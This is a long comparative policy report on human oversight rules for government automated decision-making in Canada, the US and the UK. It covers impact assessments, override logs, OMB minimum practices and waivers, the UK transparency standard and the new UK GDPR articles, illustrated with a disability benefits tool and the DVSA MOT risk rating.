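*AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) is a submission to the directive's fourth review from AIGS Canada, a non-profit group concerned with AI governance and safety. It calls for stronger human oversight, continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Its models are nuclear power and aviation. These measures suit advanced AI in high-stakes work better than a simple formula that sorts permit applications, and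 the directive covers both.

### Recording overrides

The 2023 text does not use the word "override." Departments had to document the system's decisions and monitor outcomes, but they could do both without recording how often their officers disagreed with the system. The proposed duty would require them to record this at all four levels.

In the 2025 wording of the AIA, two mitigation questions cover whether there is a process to log overrides and whether the audit trail shows who the authorised decision-maker is. A department that answers "No" to both can still launch its system.

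An override log is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose officers review 1,000 scored claims and override 20. The score may be right nearly every time, or the officers may rarely question it. If a second team rechecks all 1,000 claims from the original documents and finds 80 wrong scores, the officers caught at most a quarter of the errors. The proposed text would not specifically require such a recheck, although a department could carry one out as part of its duty to monitor outcomes.

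The log will probably contain fewer overrides for Level I and II systems, because no officer has to see each case. Overrides would come mainly from quality checks and complaints. A low count would be weak evidence of accuracy, because most wrong results would never reach anyone able to reverse them.

### Peer review, training and approval

Other duties, including notice and explanation, increase with the impact level. Three of them affect how well a person can check the system: having outside experts examine it before launch, training staff to use it, and getting a senior official's approval.

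| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review, both texts | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Training, 2023 | None | Documentation on design and functions | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Training, proposed | General training for each role | General training for each role | Recurring training that includes technical aspects | Recurring training that includes technical aspects |
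| Approval, 2023 | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
| Approval, proposed | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The experts may come from government, a university or a non-governmental organisation, or be contractors paid by the department. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* gives examples of suitable experience, such as studying the social effects of programmes, testing data for bias, or building automated systems. Reviewers also need security clearance. The January 2025 edition (Government of Canada, 2025) confirms that one expert is enough at Level III. A system that moves from Level II to Level III therefore needs a human decision-maker but no additional reviewer.

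The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* identified weaknesses in the rules on peer review and found the timing of the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) unclear. The 2023 amendments then required departments to publish both the AIA and the peer review findings before launching a system, according to the government's announcement to the heads of departments.

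The 2024 proposal would also remove the option to publish a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts, and it would have the experts review the AIA and its supporting documents along with the system. Under the 2023 text, an expert could examine a tool thoroughly without checking whether the department had scored it correctly. A reviewer who reads the AIA can question a doubtful answer before it causes a Level III system to launch at Level II. Level I systems have no reviewer, so nobody outside the department would check a score that was much too low.

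The proposal would extend the 2023 text's training requirements to Level I and to every employee who develops, uses, manages or makes decisions relating to a system. But it would drop the Level IV requirement for a means of verifying that staff had completed their courses. Neither text mentions automation bias. A mitigation question in the AIA covers whether staff have been trained on that risk, so a department can earn points for such training even though the directive doesn't expressly require it.

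Under the proposal, an assistant deputy minister, the official in charge of a branch of a department, would have to approve even a Level I system. This duty would give a named senior person a reason to ask questions, but the same official is responsible for the programme that would use the tool, which limits how independent the approval can be. Before launch, the department would also have to send the Secretariat a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent. At Level IV, the decision goes outside the department, to the Treasury Board.

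### Self-scoring and the single threshold

Leaving the scoring to departments has practical advantages. The team that builds a system knows more about its data and purpose than a central office could learn quickly. The Secretariat recommends a team with mixed expertise and tells departments to consult their lawyers, privacy officials and diversity specialists. Completing the questionnaire also makes a team consider matters it might otherwise skip, such as which clients an error would hurt most.

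Publishing an assessment lets outsiders check how its score was calculated. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* from Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) covers a prototype AI assistant meant to help clear a backlog of pay cases. It rated the prototype at Level II, and the published version shows the points beside the answers. Readers who think an answer is wrong can work out how correcting it would change the total. They would find it much harder to judge whether an answer is true, because that may depend on contracts and test results that the department has not released.

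The weakness is that the team answering the questions has an interest in the result, since a lower level means less work and an earlier launch. Several of the most important answers are also matters of opinion. For example, the department itself decides whether the effect on people's rights is "moderate" or "high". It must explain each rating, but two careful teams could rate the same benefits tool differently.

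Teams can also see the result before they commit to it. An older version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* invited them to use the online tool as many times as they needed, and the government did not store their answers. A team can use this to compare two designs or to find out which answer would bring its score below 51%, and the published version would not show which it had done.

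The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) raised the need to verify compliance and proposed that an assistant deputy minister sign off on each AIA. The current directive requires departments to approve their AIAs when they review and update them. Approval makes someone accountable for a false or careless answer, but it is not an independent check.

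Officials chose the points and have since changed them. *AI Governance on the Ground*, a 2024 account by the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, describes how Treasury Board staff updated the criteria and scoring over time, and reports that they call the AIA a work in progress. Revising a new tool is sensible, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare. The employment insurance tool's 30 points were 23.8% of the old total and would be 17.8% of the current one, although the questions have changed too.

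In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, defended its use of levels, arguing that different uses carry different kinds of harm. She also said that departments putting the directive into practice wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one. A department can therefore learn from its score that a person must decide, but not how long that person should spend on a file or how many errors are too many.

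A fixed threshold avoids the American argument over whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. A Canadian department can't avoid the Level III requirement by claiming that its officers give the output little weight. But small differences matter too much near the threshold. A single three-point answer can raise the raw score from 84, where the software makes the decision, to 87, where a person must.

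The credit makes this worse, because it can move a system below the threshold for requiring a person to make the final decision without changing how a wrong decision affects the claimant. The government could keep the credit as an incentive but apply it only to duties such as peer review and approval, and use the raw score to decide whether a person must make the final decision. An officer would then still make the final decision in cases handled by the disability tool, which scored 95 points, however good the tool's audit trail was.

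## What do the US memoranda require before an agency may use high-impact AI?

OMB's rules require an agency to put seven minimum practices in place for its high-impact AI, including human oversight. An agency that does not meet them all must get a waiver from its own Chief AI Officer or stop using the AI. The rules do not require a person to make the final decision, even in the highest-stakes cases, although other laws may.

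### The 2024 memorandum

The practices date from March 2024 and OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. Nine of them applied to all safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI. Before using such AI, an agency had to assess its impact, test it in a real-world context, and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. While using it, the agency had to:

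- monitor how well it worked and how it affected rights and safety;
- review its risks at least once a year, with new tests;
- deal with any new risks;
- train the people who operated it;
- add human oversight to decisions that could significantly affect rights or safety;
- describe it in plain language in the agency's AI use case inventory, the list of AI uses that each agency must publish every year.

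Agencies had six more duties for rights-impacting AI. They had to check for discrimination and reduce it, keep monitoring for it, consult affected communities, notify people of adverse decisions, offer human reconsideration, and let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable. All 15 duties would have applied to the disability scoring tool.

Under M-24-10, an agency was also not supposed to use AI if the expected benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks. The same applied if tests did not show both that the AI would deliver its benefits and that the agency had sufficiently reduced the risks.

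Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply. An agency that could not meet that deadline for a particular use could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year. It had to apply before 15 October 2024, explain the difficulty, describe its interim safeguards and give a plan for full compliance. A Chief AI Officer could also waive individual practices without OMB's approval. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the 2024 inventories had to cover compliance for each of these uses, including how the agency tested the AI and whether it had consulted affected groups.

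OMB rescinded M-24-10 on 3 April 2025, four months after the deadline.

### Testing and assessment before launch

OMB's M-25-21 requires agencies to document how they implement all seven practices, but it details the contents of only one document, the impact assessment. For the other practices, agencies largely choose their own form of evidence.

First, before deployment, the agency must develop tests and plans for reducing risk that reflect the results it expects in real use. If it lacks access to the code or data of AI it has bought, as is often the case, it must test the AI another way, such as by sending it queries and examining the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. The test report and risk plan would be evidence of compliance. For the disability tool, the agency could usefully run a test on old claims that officials had refused and later granted on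 appeal. If claimants with gaps in their treatment kept scoring low, the agency would discover the flaw before it affected new claimants.

OMB does not set a pass mark for these tests. It requires agencies to stop using AI if they cannot properly mitigate its risks, but each agency judges what counts as proper mitigation.

The impact assessment must be complete before deployment, and the agency must update it periodically. It must cover at least:

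- the AI's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the agency's existing process;
- the quality of the data and the capability of the model;
- potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, including the effects of not using the AI;
- a schedule for reassessment;
- costs and expected savings;
- the comments of an independent reviewer;
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

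The reviewer must work inside the agency and must not have helped develop the AI. The agency must record the reviewer's comments and show them to the person who signs. It does not have to act on them, so a reviewer who finds a serious gap cannot block the launch. But the signature makes it harder for an official to claim later that nobody mentioned the problem.

OMB does not tell agencies to publish these assessments, so outsiders may never see them. By contrast, outsiders can recalculate the score in a Canadian Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

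### Monitoring and training

After launch, the agency must test the AI and conduct "periodic human review" of it, where feasible. In these reviews, people examine the system as a whole, not individual decisions. The tests and reviews are meant to find harm to performance or security, including possible violations of privacy and civil rights law, and to detect changes in the system, its data or its setting. The agency must then take suitable steps to reduce the harm. Dated test results and a record of the resulting changes would be good evidence of compliance.

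Under M-24-10, an agency had to repeat its real-world testing at least once a year and after any significant modification, and an internal authority outside the project had to take part in the review. OMB no longer sets an interval, so an agency can now test a stable tool less often. This may save work, but a tool can become less accurate without any change to its software. For example, if clinics start recording appointments differently, the disability formula may wrongly count the new records as gaps in treatment.

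Agencies must train operators to interpret the AI's output, act on it and manage its risks. The training must be specific to the system and how the agency uses it, and the agency decides how often to repeat it. Agencies must also assess and oversee their operators. Course materials, attendance lists and assessment results would be evidence of the training and assessment.

OMB's earlier memorandum, M-24-10, defined automation bias and required operator training to combat it. M-25-21 omits both the definition and the requirement. Agencies can still cover automation bias in training as one of a system's risks, but a course that only explains how to read a score might now satisfy the training requirement.

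### What counts as suitable oversight

M-25-21 requires "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". OMB does not define "suitable" or specify whether a person must act before or after the decision, how many cases they must see, what information they need, or whether they must be able to override the AI.

A benefits agency could plausibly defend any of these arrangements for the disability tool:

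- An officer reads every file and makes every decision.
- The software grants claims that score 30 or more, and an officer decides the rest.
- The software decides every claim, and a manager checks a sample each month and can switch the tool off.

The claimant with multiple sclerosis scored 28, so an officer would open her file under the first two arrangements. Under the third, probably nobody would read her doctor's letter unless she appealed.

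The first arrangement is the most thorough, but under the reasoning OPM applies to hiring, it could remove the tool from the high-impact category. The minimum practices would then apply mainly to tools with less human review.

The 2024 wording was somewhat firmer. Each agency had to identify the decisions in which its AI could not act without additional human oversight. An auditor could have asked for that list and compared it with what the agency did. But the agency chose which decisions to include, and OMB did not require a person to make any of them.

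The practice also covers fail-safes, which limit the harm when AI goes wrong. M-24-10 required one wherever a person could not intervene immediately in a significant decision. OMB now requires one "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices", so an agency that has never used fail-safes could argue that it need not add one. Both memoranda give the example of a safety mechanism that has to act at once, because waiting for approval would defeat its purpose. In a benefits office, a fail-safe could send a claim unscored to an officer whenever the medical records were incomplete.

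To prove suitable oversight, an agency would need a written procedure that names who can intervene, when, and with what powers. Records of interventions would be stronger evidence, because a procedure can exist without anyone using it. OMB does not specifically require a log of overrides, which Canada proposed in 2024.

M-26-04, the December 2025 memorandum on buying large language models, adds no duty of human review. In it, OMB says that complying with the memorandum and earlier policies, including M-25-21, will ensure that humans are accountable for decisions involving these models. The memorandum may help reviewers indirectly, because agencies must ask vendors for user guides and documents that often summarise a model's known risks and test scores. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

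### Appeals and feedback

The last two practices concern people outside the agency. People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. An agency can adapt an existing appeals process. The evidence would be the written procedure and figures on how many people used it and how long they waited.

The agency must also, where appropriate, give users and the public a way to submit feedback, and use what it learns in decisions about the AI. OMB suggests surveys, public hearings, requests for comments, and watching people try the system. None of these methods is compulsory, so a feedback form could be enough. The agency would need a record of the comments and what it did about them to show that the form had any effect.

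### Who decides within the agency

Every agency must have a Chief AI Officer, whose duties include overseeing compliance, setting up the process for identifying high-impact uses and keeping a central record of them. The officer must also promote AI adoption. In large agencies, a governance board chaired by an official at deputy secretary level coordinates the work.

OMB wants trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to accept the risk, and the Chief AI Officer does not have to approve each system. OMB encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the programme's results. These officials know what the tool is for and what harm a delay would cause, but they also have the most to gain from launching it. M-25-21 does not require approval from outside the agency for any high-impact use, whereas Canada requires the Treasury Board's approval for a Level IV system.

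Whether a use counts as high-impact depends heavily on the agency's own judgment, as a dispute at the Small Business Administration shows. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the agency was piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans. Its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, considered this a high-impact use, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes detecting fraud against government services, but only when the output is a principal basis for a decision or action.

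Calling the use a pilot would not settle the dispute either, because not every pilot is exempt. The inspector general recommended that the agency improve its process for identifying high-impact uses, and the agency agreed.

### Waivers

A Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of the minimum practices for a specific use, including human oversight. The officer must put the decision in writing and base it on a risk assessment of that system in its setting. There are two permitted grounds:

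- Meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall.
- Meeting it would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

The first ground could cover a tool that warns hospitals about faulty equipment, if switching it off to finish an assessment would endanger patients. The second is much more open to interpretation because OMB does not define an unacceptable impediment. An agency with a large backlog of claims could argue that further testing would delay urgent payments. That might be true, but a backlog also pressures officers to accept scores without reading the files, which makes the safeguards more important.

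The officer cannot delegate the power to grant waivers. The officer must certify each year that every waiver is still valid, and must reassess a waiver if the conditions of use change significantly. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the officer must report its scope, justification and evidence to OMB. Waivers do not need OMB's approval, and there is no limit on how many years they can last.

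The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as law and government policy allow, or state that it has no waivers. M-24-10 already required this.

### The deadline and the duty to stop

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had implemented the minimum practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function. Doing this safely may take time, since switching off a benefits tool overnight could leave people unpaid, but OMB does not say how much.

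M-25-21 has no procedure for extensions. An agency that missed the deadline could keep a non-compliant tool running only with a waiver, under the pilot exemption, or by determining that the use was not high-impact after all. Under the 2024 rules, an agency that needed more time could ask OMB for an extension but had to present a plan. Without that option, agencies have a stronger reason to reclassify a tool.

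OMB can check compliance through periodic reviews, the annual inventories or requests for an agency's documents. Agencies had 180 days to publish a plan for complying with the memorandum, and must publish another every two years until 2036. These plans set out what an agency intends to do, so they do not prove that any particular tool complies.

OMB also states that M-25-21 creates no rights or obligations for the public. The disability claimant could not rely on the memorandum alone to overturn the refusal of her claim in court, even if the agency had skipped every required practice. She would need an existing right of appeal or another law.

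### What changed between the two memoranda

The table compares the rules in M-24-10 with those in M-25-21.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI | High-impact AI | Merged |
| Testing before use | Conditions close to real use; the agency should not use AI that fails to show its benefits and adequate control of risks | Tests and risk plans that reflect expected real-world results; no pass mark | Weakened |
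| Impact assessment | Benefits should meaningfully outweigh risks | No such test; adds costs and a signature accepting the risk | Kept, with a weaker standard |
| Independent review | A separate practice; the reviewer checks that benefits outweigh risks | Part of the impact assessment; the reviewer comments on gaps | Merged and weakened |
| Monitoring | Review and new tests at least once a year | Periodic testing and review, where feasible | Weakened |
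| Training | Periodic and specific to the system; covers automation bias | Periodic and specific to the system | Kept, without automation bias |
| Human oversight | The agency identifies decisions that AI cannot make without additional oversight | Oversight "suitable" for the use | Weakened |
| Discrimination | Tests for disparities between groups, mitigation and continued monitoring | Covered in the general assessment and monitoring | Merged and weakened |
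| Public involvement | Consultation with affected communities | A way to submit feedback, where appropriate | Weakened |
| Human review and appeal | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | For all high-impact AI, when appropriate | Kept and extended |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | No such practice | Dropped |
| Plain-language public notice | Required | No such practice | Dropped |
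| Opting out | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible | Mostly dropped |
| Waivers | Two grounds, annual certification, report to OMB, public summary | The same | Kept |
| Extensions | Up to one year, from OMB | None | Dropped |
| Pilots with real users | Not exempt | Exempt under certain conditions | Weakened |
| Finding that a presumed use is not covered | The Chief AI Officer decides after a risk assessment and reports to OMB within 30 days | An official notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing; OMB can ask to see it | Weakened |

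The last row is less certain than the others because the main text of M-25-21 requires agencies to report only waivers directly to OMB, while a summary table at the end also requires them to report determinations.

OMB kept the basic structure of the 2024 rules, so a tool that fully met them would probably need little new work beyond the cost analysis and the signature. Most of what OMB removed was specific, including the annual interval for retesting, the rule for rejecting a tool and the named bias that operator training had to address. These requirements were among the easiest for an auditor to check.

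### The arguments over the change

When it released the new memoranda, the White House (2025) argued that the government must use American innovation to serve the public better. In M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to remove unnecessary requirements and to keep safeguards proportionate to the risk. Some of the 2024 procedure did overlap, since an agency had to weigh benefits against risks in its impact assessment, when it tested the AI, and in the independent evaluation.

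A single category would also make the work significantly easier for agencies because they would have only one determination to make, Quinn Anex-Ries said in *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anex-Ries is a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group that is often critical of government AI.

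Slow adoption also does harm. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* reports an average hiring time of 87 days and says agencies' "overly cautious" reading of the high-impact standard has held back AI that could help. Delay also harms a claimant who waits months for a disability benefit, and a decent tool might shorten her wait. These harms are a stronger reason to cut paperwork that never changed a decision than to cut testing, because a fast tool with a serious flaw refuses more people before anyone notices.

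The main objection before the change was about transparency. In a March 2025 letter, a coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union urged OMB to keep the plain-language descriptions in the inventories and the notices to people negatively affected by AI (ACLU, 2025). OMB left both out of the new minimum practices. It kept the right to human review and appeal, but a claimant who does not know that software scored her claim may appeal without questioning the score.

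After OPM issued its hiring memo, Anex-Ries told Alder that a tool can have a significant effect on an outcome without an agency treating it as high-impact, and then none of the practices apply. In their latest inventories, agencies often reasoned that a tool was not high-impact if it did not directly make the decision. M-24-10 had the same problem, because it also depended on whether the output was a principal basis for a decision. But under M-24-10, the Chief AI Officer had to carry out a documented risk assessment before exempting a use presumed to be covered, and OMB received the evidence within 30 days. Restoring those two steps would burden agencies far less than restoring all 15 practices, and would let OMB see which tools agencies had exempted and why.

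## What does the UK standard require, and does any UK rule demand human review?

No general UK rule requires a person to review every important decision that involves a government tool, although the law on a particular benefit or service may require this. The transparency standard, the ATRS, requires a department to describe its tool and any human review of the output. A department with no human review can meet the standard by saying so. Data protection law does give people a right to human intervention after some automated decisions.

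### The ATRS template

An ATRS record has two tiers. Tier 1 is a short summary for the general public, with the tool's name, a description of how it works and why the body uses it, a web link and a contact address. The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit advises teams to keep each answer to a couple of sentences. Tier 2 is for journalists, campaign groups and other public bodies. Its fields cover:

- the team, the accountable senior official and any outside supplier;
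- the tool's purpose, the process it replaced and the alternatives the body considered;
- the tool's place in the decision;
- the design of the software and the model, and how well the model performs;
- the data, including any sensitive attributes;
- the risks, what the body does about them, and any impact assessments.

The part on the tool's role in the decision has six fields, which contain most of the information about human review. The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit illustrates these fields with a fictional council tool that allocates secondary school places.

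| Field | Answer in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Process integration | The tool recommends a place for each child, and the admissions team reviews the results before families hear them. |
| Provided information | Staff see the factors behind each recommendation and a map of applicants' homes. |
| Human decisions and review | Staff can override the tool, schools can check their own allocations, and a director approves the outcome. |
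| Frequency and scale of usage | The tool makes about 3,000 decisions a year. |
| Required training | Each officer learns how to use the tool and deal with faults. |
| Appeals and review | Families can appeal to human officers within two weeks. |

The guidance suggests about 150 words in total for the six fields, or about 25 words each. That is enough to say that officers can override a tool, but not to show whether they do.

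The invented council also uses overrides and successful appeals to measure the model's performance. An outsider would want these figures most, but the guidance lets each team choose its own measures, so a real body can leave them out. If a tool needs no appeals process, the body explains why in a sentence. The Government Digital Service has since updated the template and guidance.

### A close reading of one record

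The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) approves the garages and testers that carry out the MOT, Britain's regular roadworthiness test for vehicles. DVSA's February 2025 record, *MOT Risk Rating*, describes a tool that helps its examiners choose which garages and testers to visit. Examiners previously chose based on the time since the last visit.

The tool looks for unusual patterns in MOT data. The agency condensed 10 million entries into 64,000 samples, apparently one for each active tester, with eight attributes each. An algorithm called local outlier factor compares each sample with its nearest neighbours. A sample scores high if the data around it is much sparser than the data around its neighbours. The tool converts the scores into red, amber or green ratings for testers and garages, which the agency updates every month.

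A garage can be unusual and still be compliant. One that mostly tests old vans might fail far more vehicles than its neighbours for good reason, and an examiner who knows the area could recognise this. The tool's value therefore depends on how examiners use the ratings.

According to the record, examiners see each rating beside other information, such as the date of the last visit, and decide the order of visits themselves. DVSA takes disciplinary action only on evidence other than the rating, such as what an examiner finds on site. It also acknowledges the risk of automation bias and of the opposite, undue distrust of the tool. It accepts that a rating may affect how an examiner perceives a garage before arriving, which means that the evidence from a visit is not fully independent of the tool.

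The record contains much less about how well this works.

| Subject | In the record | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Examiners weigh the rating with other information. | How often they put a green garage ahead of a red one |
| Time | About 150 officers use the tool daily, for 23,000 garages and 64,000 testers. | How long they spend on each garage or tester |
| Errors | The entry for model performance is "N/A". | How often visits to red, amber and green garages find problems |
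| Training | Examiners rely on expertise gained on the job. The risk section mentions training on the tool. | What the training covers and how many have completed it |
| Appeals | Examiners can report ratings they think are wrong. | Any way for a garage or tester to challenge a rating |
| Impact assessment | The entry is "N/A". | Whether the agency considered one and decided against it |

The staffing figures work out to about 153 garages per officer. An officer who reassessed all of them every month would have to cover about seven each working day, not counting individual testers. Examiners probably skip most green garages, but nothing in the record confirms this.

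An error rate would be hard to calculate even with good records. If examiners mainly visit red garages, they will find most problems there, and the tool will look accurate whether or not the green garages are any better. The agency could test the tool's accuracy by sending examiners to a random sample of garages each month without showing them the ratings, but there is no mention of such a test in the record.

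In GarageWire's trade news article *DVSA clears confusion over new MOT risk rating system*, an agency official says that staff also review the data before they plan an enforcement check. The article reports that the agency urged testers and garages with red or amber ratings not to panic, which suggests that some of them knew their ratings. According to the ATRS record, however, only examiners have access to the tool's output, and the agency counts keeping it unpublished as a safeguard against misuse. The agency may have changed who can see the ratings. In *A closer look at MOT risk rating*, on its Matters of Testing blog, it conceded that the ratings had caused "some concern".

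These gaps matter less here than they would for a benefits tool, since a wrong red rating may lead only to an unnecessary visit to a garage. But both kinds of tool use the same template, which allows "N/A" as the entry for model performance.

### The test of meaningful human involvement

The UK GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is the country's main data protection law and applies to both government and business. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". It is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one. The new safeguards apply only to decisions that are both solely automated and significant.

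The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026. The part that covers the test is ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where "ADM" means automated decision-making. Its examples of legal effects include refusing a benefit or visa, setting a tax bill and issuing a fine. A decision to visit a garage probably does not meet the test, so the MOT tool can need an ATRS record without being subject to the safeguards.

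In the ICO's view, a system that only applies a simple rule set by a person is not making its own decision. Canada treats a fixed age limit in much the same way. But according to the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), a system can make automated decisions without using AI. A long formula that staff wrote by hand could therefore come under the UK articles if it evaluates people's circumstances, although the American minimum practices would not cover it.

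For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO says the person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, and the organisation should record the reviewer's part in it. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement either. The organisation must also consider how far a decision relies on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to evaluate someone or predict their behaviour. Profiling can be so complex that a reviewer struggles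 to challenge the result.

The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. In *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, Rijo (2026) mentions this convention when describing a later ICO document. Under the draft, an organisation must ensure that human involvement is active and comes before it applies the decision, and it should meet the five criteria and keep the record. A department that kept no record of what its reviewers did could therefore still argue that they took a meaningful part, but it would have little evidence.

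### Real and token involvement

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on employers that used automated tools to score job applicants. Most of them believed that the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. The evidence suggested that the tools did more than that, because managers with many applications concentrated on the high scorers and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of the rest.

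In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can open each candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. It does find meaningful involvement in another example, where a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers and considers other evidence, such as CVs, before deciding.

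These findings concern recruitment and do not measure how often government officials behave the same way. But a benefits office has the same pressures of volume and time, and the disability claim described earlier fits the pattern closely. By the ICO's reasoning, the officer's refusal was probably a solely automated decision.

The UK test resembles OPM's functional test for hiring tools in the United States. However, OPM classifies a whole use of AI, while the ICO looks at each decision. Under the UK test, if two claimants went through the same office on the same day and an officer skimmed only one of their files, only that claimant would have the additional rights.

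A department would then owe the safeguards only to claimants whose files its officers had not read properly, and it would rarely know who they were. The simplest solution is to offer the safeguards to everyone. The ICO already recommends this when an organisation cannot tell which people a decision significantly affects.

### The safeguards for solely automated decisions

Article 22C of the *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* requires four safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations about it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

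In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement takes place while the organisation is making the decision, and determines whether the decision is solely automated. Intervention comes afterwards, if the person affected asks for it. The reviewer should have the authority to change the result, see the original facts the system used, and consider any new evidence. In the disability case, that would mean reading the doctor's letter and hearing the claimant's explanation of the gap in her treatment.

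The organisation must respond within one month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several. Nothing in Articles 22A to 22D suspends a refusal in the meantime, so a claimant could go without the benefit for three months while waiting for an answer.

The ICO also says organisations should monitor the results of these reviews, because frequent changes to decisions may indicate a fault in the system. For a benefits tool, this would show how often reviews change decisions, a figure the MOT record lacks, although it would cover only people who asked for a review. In the draft guidance, the ICO does not tell organisations to publish this figure.

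### Stricter rules for sensitive data

Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use special category data, which includes data on health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. An organisation may base a significant decision on such data without meaningful human involvement only if one of these conditions applies:

- The decision is based entirely on data that the person has explicitly consented to the organisation using.
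- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person, and there is a substantial public interest.
- The law requires or authorises the decision, and there is a substantial public interest.

Even a small amount of sensitive data triggers the restriction, according to the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026). Inferences can count as sensitive data too, if the organisation intends to infer something sensitive or treats people differently because of the inference. The disability tool uses medical records, so the restriction applies to it.

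A benefits department would probably rely on legal authority, because it has no contract with the claimant and she can hardly consent freely if refusing might mean losing the benefit. The ICO interprets "authorised by law" broadly, so no statute needs to mention automation. A general statutory or common law power may be enough if automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to achieve the purpose, and the department should be able to show that it is. The department must also identify one of 23 substantial public interest conditions in UK law. It must therefore justify automated refusals based on health data, but the restriction does not guarantee that an officer will make the decision.

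A department needs a lawful basis for automated decisions even when the data is not sensitive. ICO's *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026) explains that a public authority will usually rely on its public task, meaning a function or power that the law gives it. The automated decision-making must be necessary for that task, and greater speed or consistency is not enough. If the department could reasonably do the job by less intrusive means, it cannot use this basis. This necessity test may be the most demanding part of the rules for government, because an officer could nearly always read the file instead, though it is arguable whether that is reasonable when, say, 50,000 claims are waiting.

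Different provisions apply to law enforcement and the intelligence services, under the Data Protection Act 2018.

### The status of the guidance

The ICO had apparently not finalised the guidance by mid-November 2026. The consultation ended on 29 May, according to the law firm Wiggin, and another firm, Edwin Coe, expected a final version later in the year. The ICO's landing page for the guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), keeps the previous version available until the new one is final. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising dated 13 November, still listed the regulator's "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among its next steps.

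On 30 September 2026 the Information Commission replaced the ICO, with the same powers but a board instead of a single commissioner, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). It must produce a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which it will take into account when it enforces the law. In October it was still collecting evidence for the code, with a 20 November deadline for submissions on AI agents, Rijo reports. Until the guidance is final, departments have the binding text of the articles and a non-binding draft explanation of what "meaningful" means.

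### The arguments over the more permissive rules

The old Article 22 allowed significant decisions to be made solely by automated means on only three grounds, which ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* lists as necessity for a contract, authorisation by domestic law, and explicit consent. Similar conditions now apply only when the decision uses sensitive data. Wiggin quotes the government as calling the result a "more permissive framework". Slaughter and May, a law firm, says the aim is to balance support for innovation with protection for individuals.

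The main arguments for the change are speed and consistency. Automation can handle large volumes quickly and apply the same criteria to everyone, and an organisation can audit and improve those criteria, as the ICO points out. A formula treats identical records the same way, even where two officers might treat the same doctor's letter differently.

The new rules also reduce the incentive to add a human reviewer just for appearance. Under the old article, an organisation without one of the three grounds had to involve a person in the decision, and the easiest way to appear to comply was to have someone approve every output. It can now automate the decision openly and provide the safeguards. The claimant may be better off with an openly automated refusal and a proper review on request than with an officer who only looks at the score. The change is probably smaller for government departments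 than for businesses, since many departments could already point to legal authority for their decisions.

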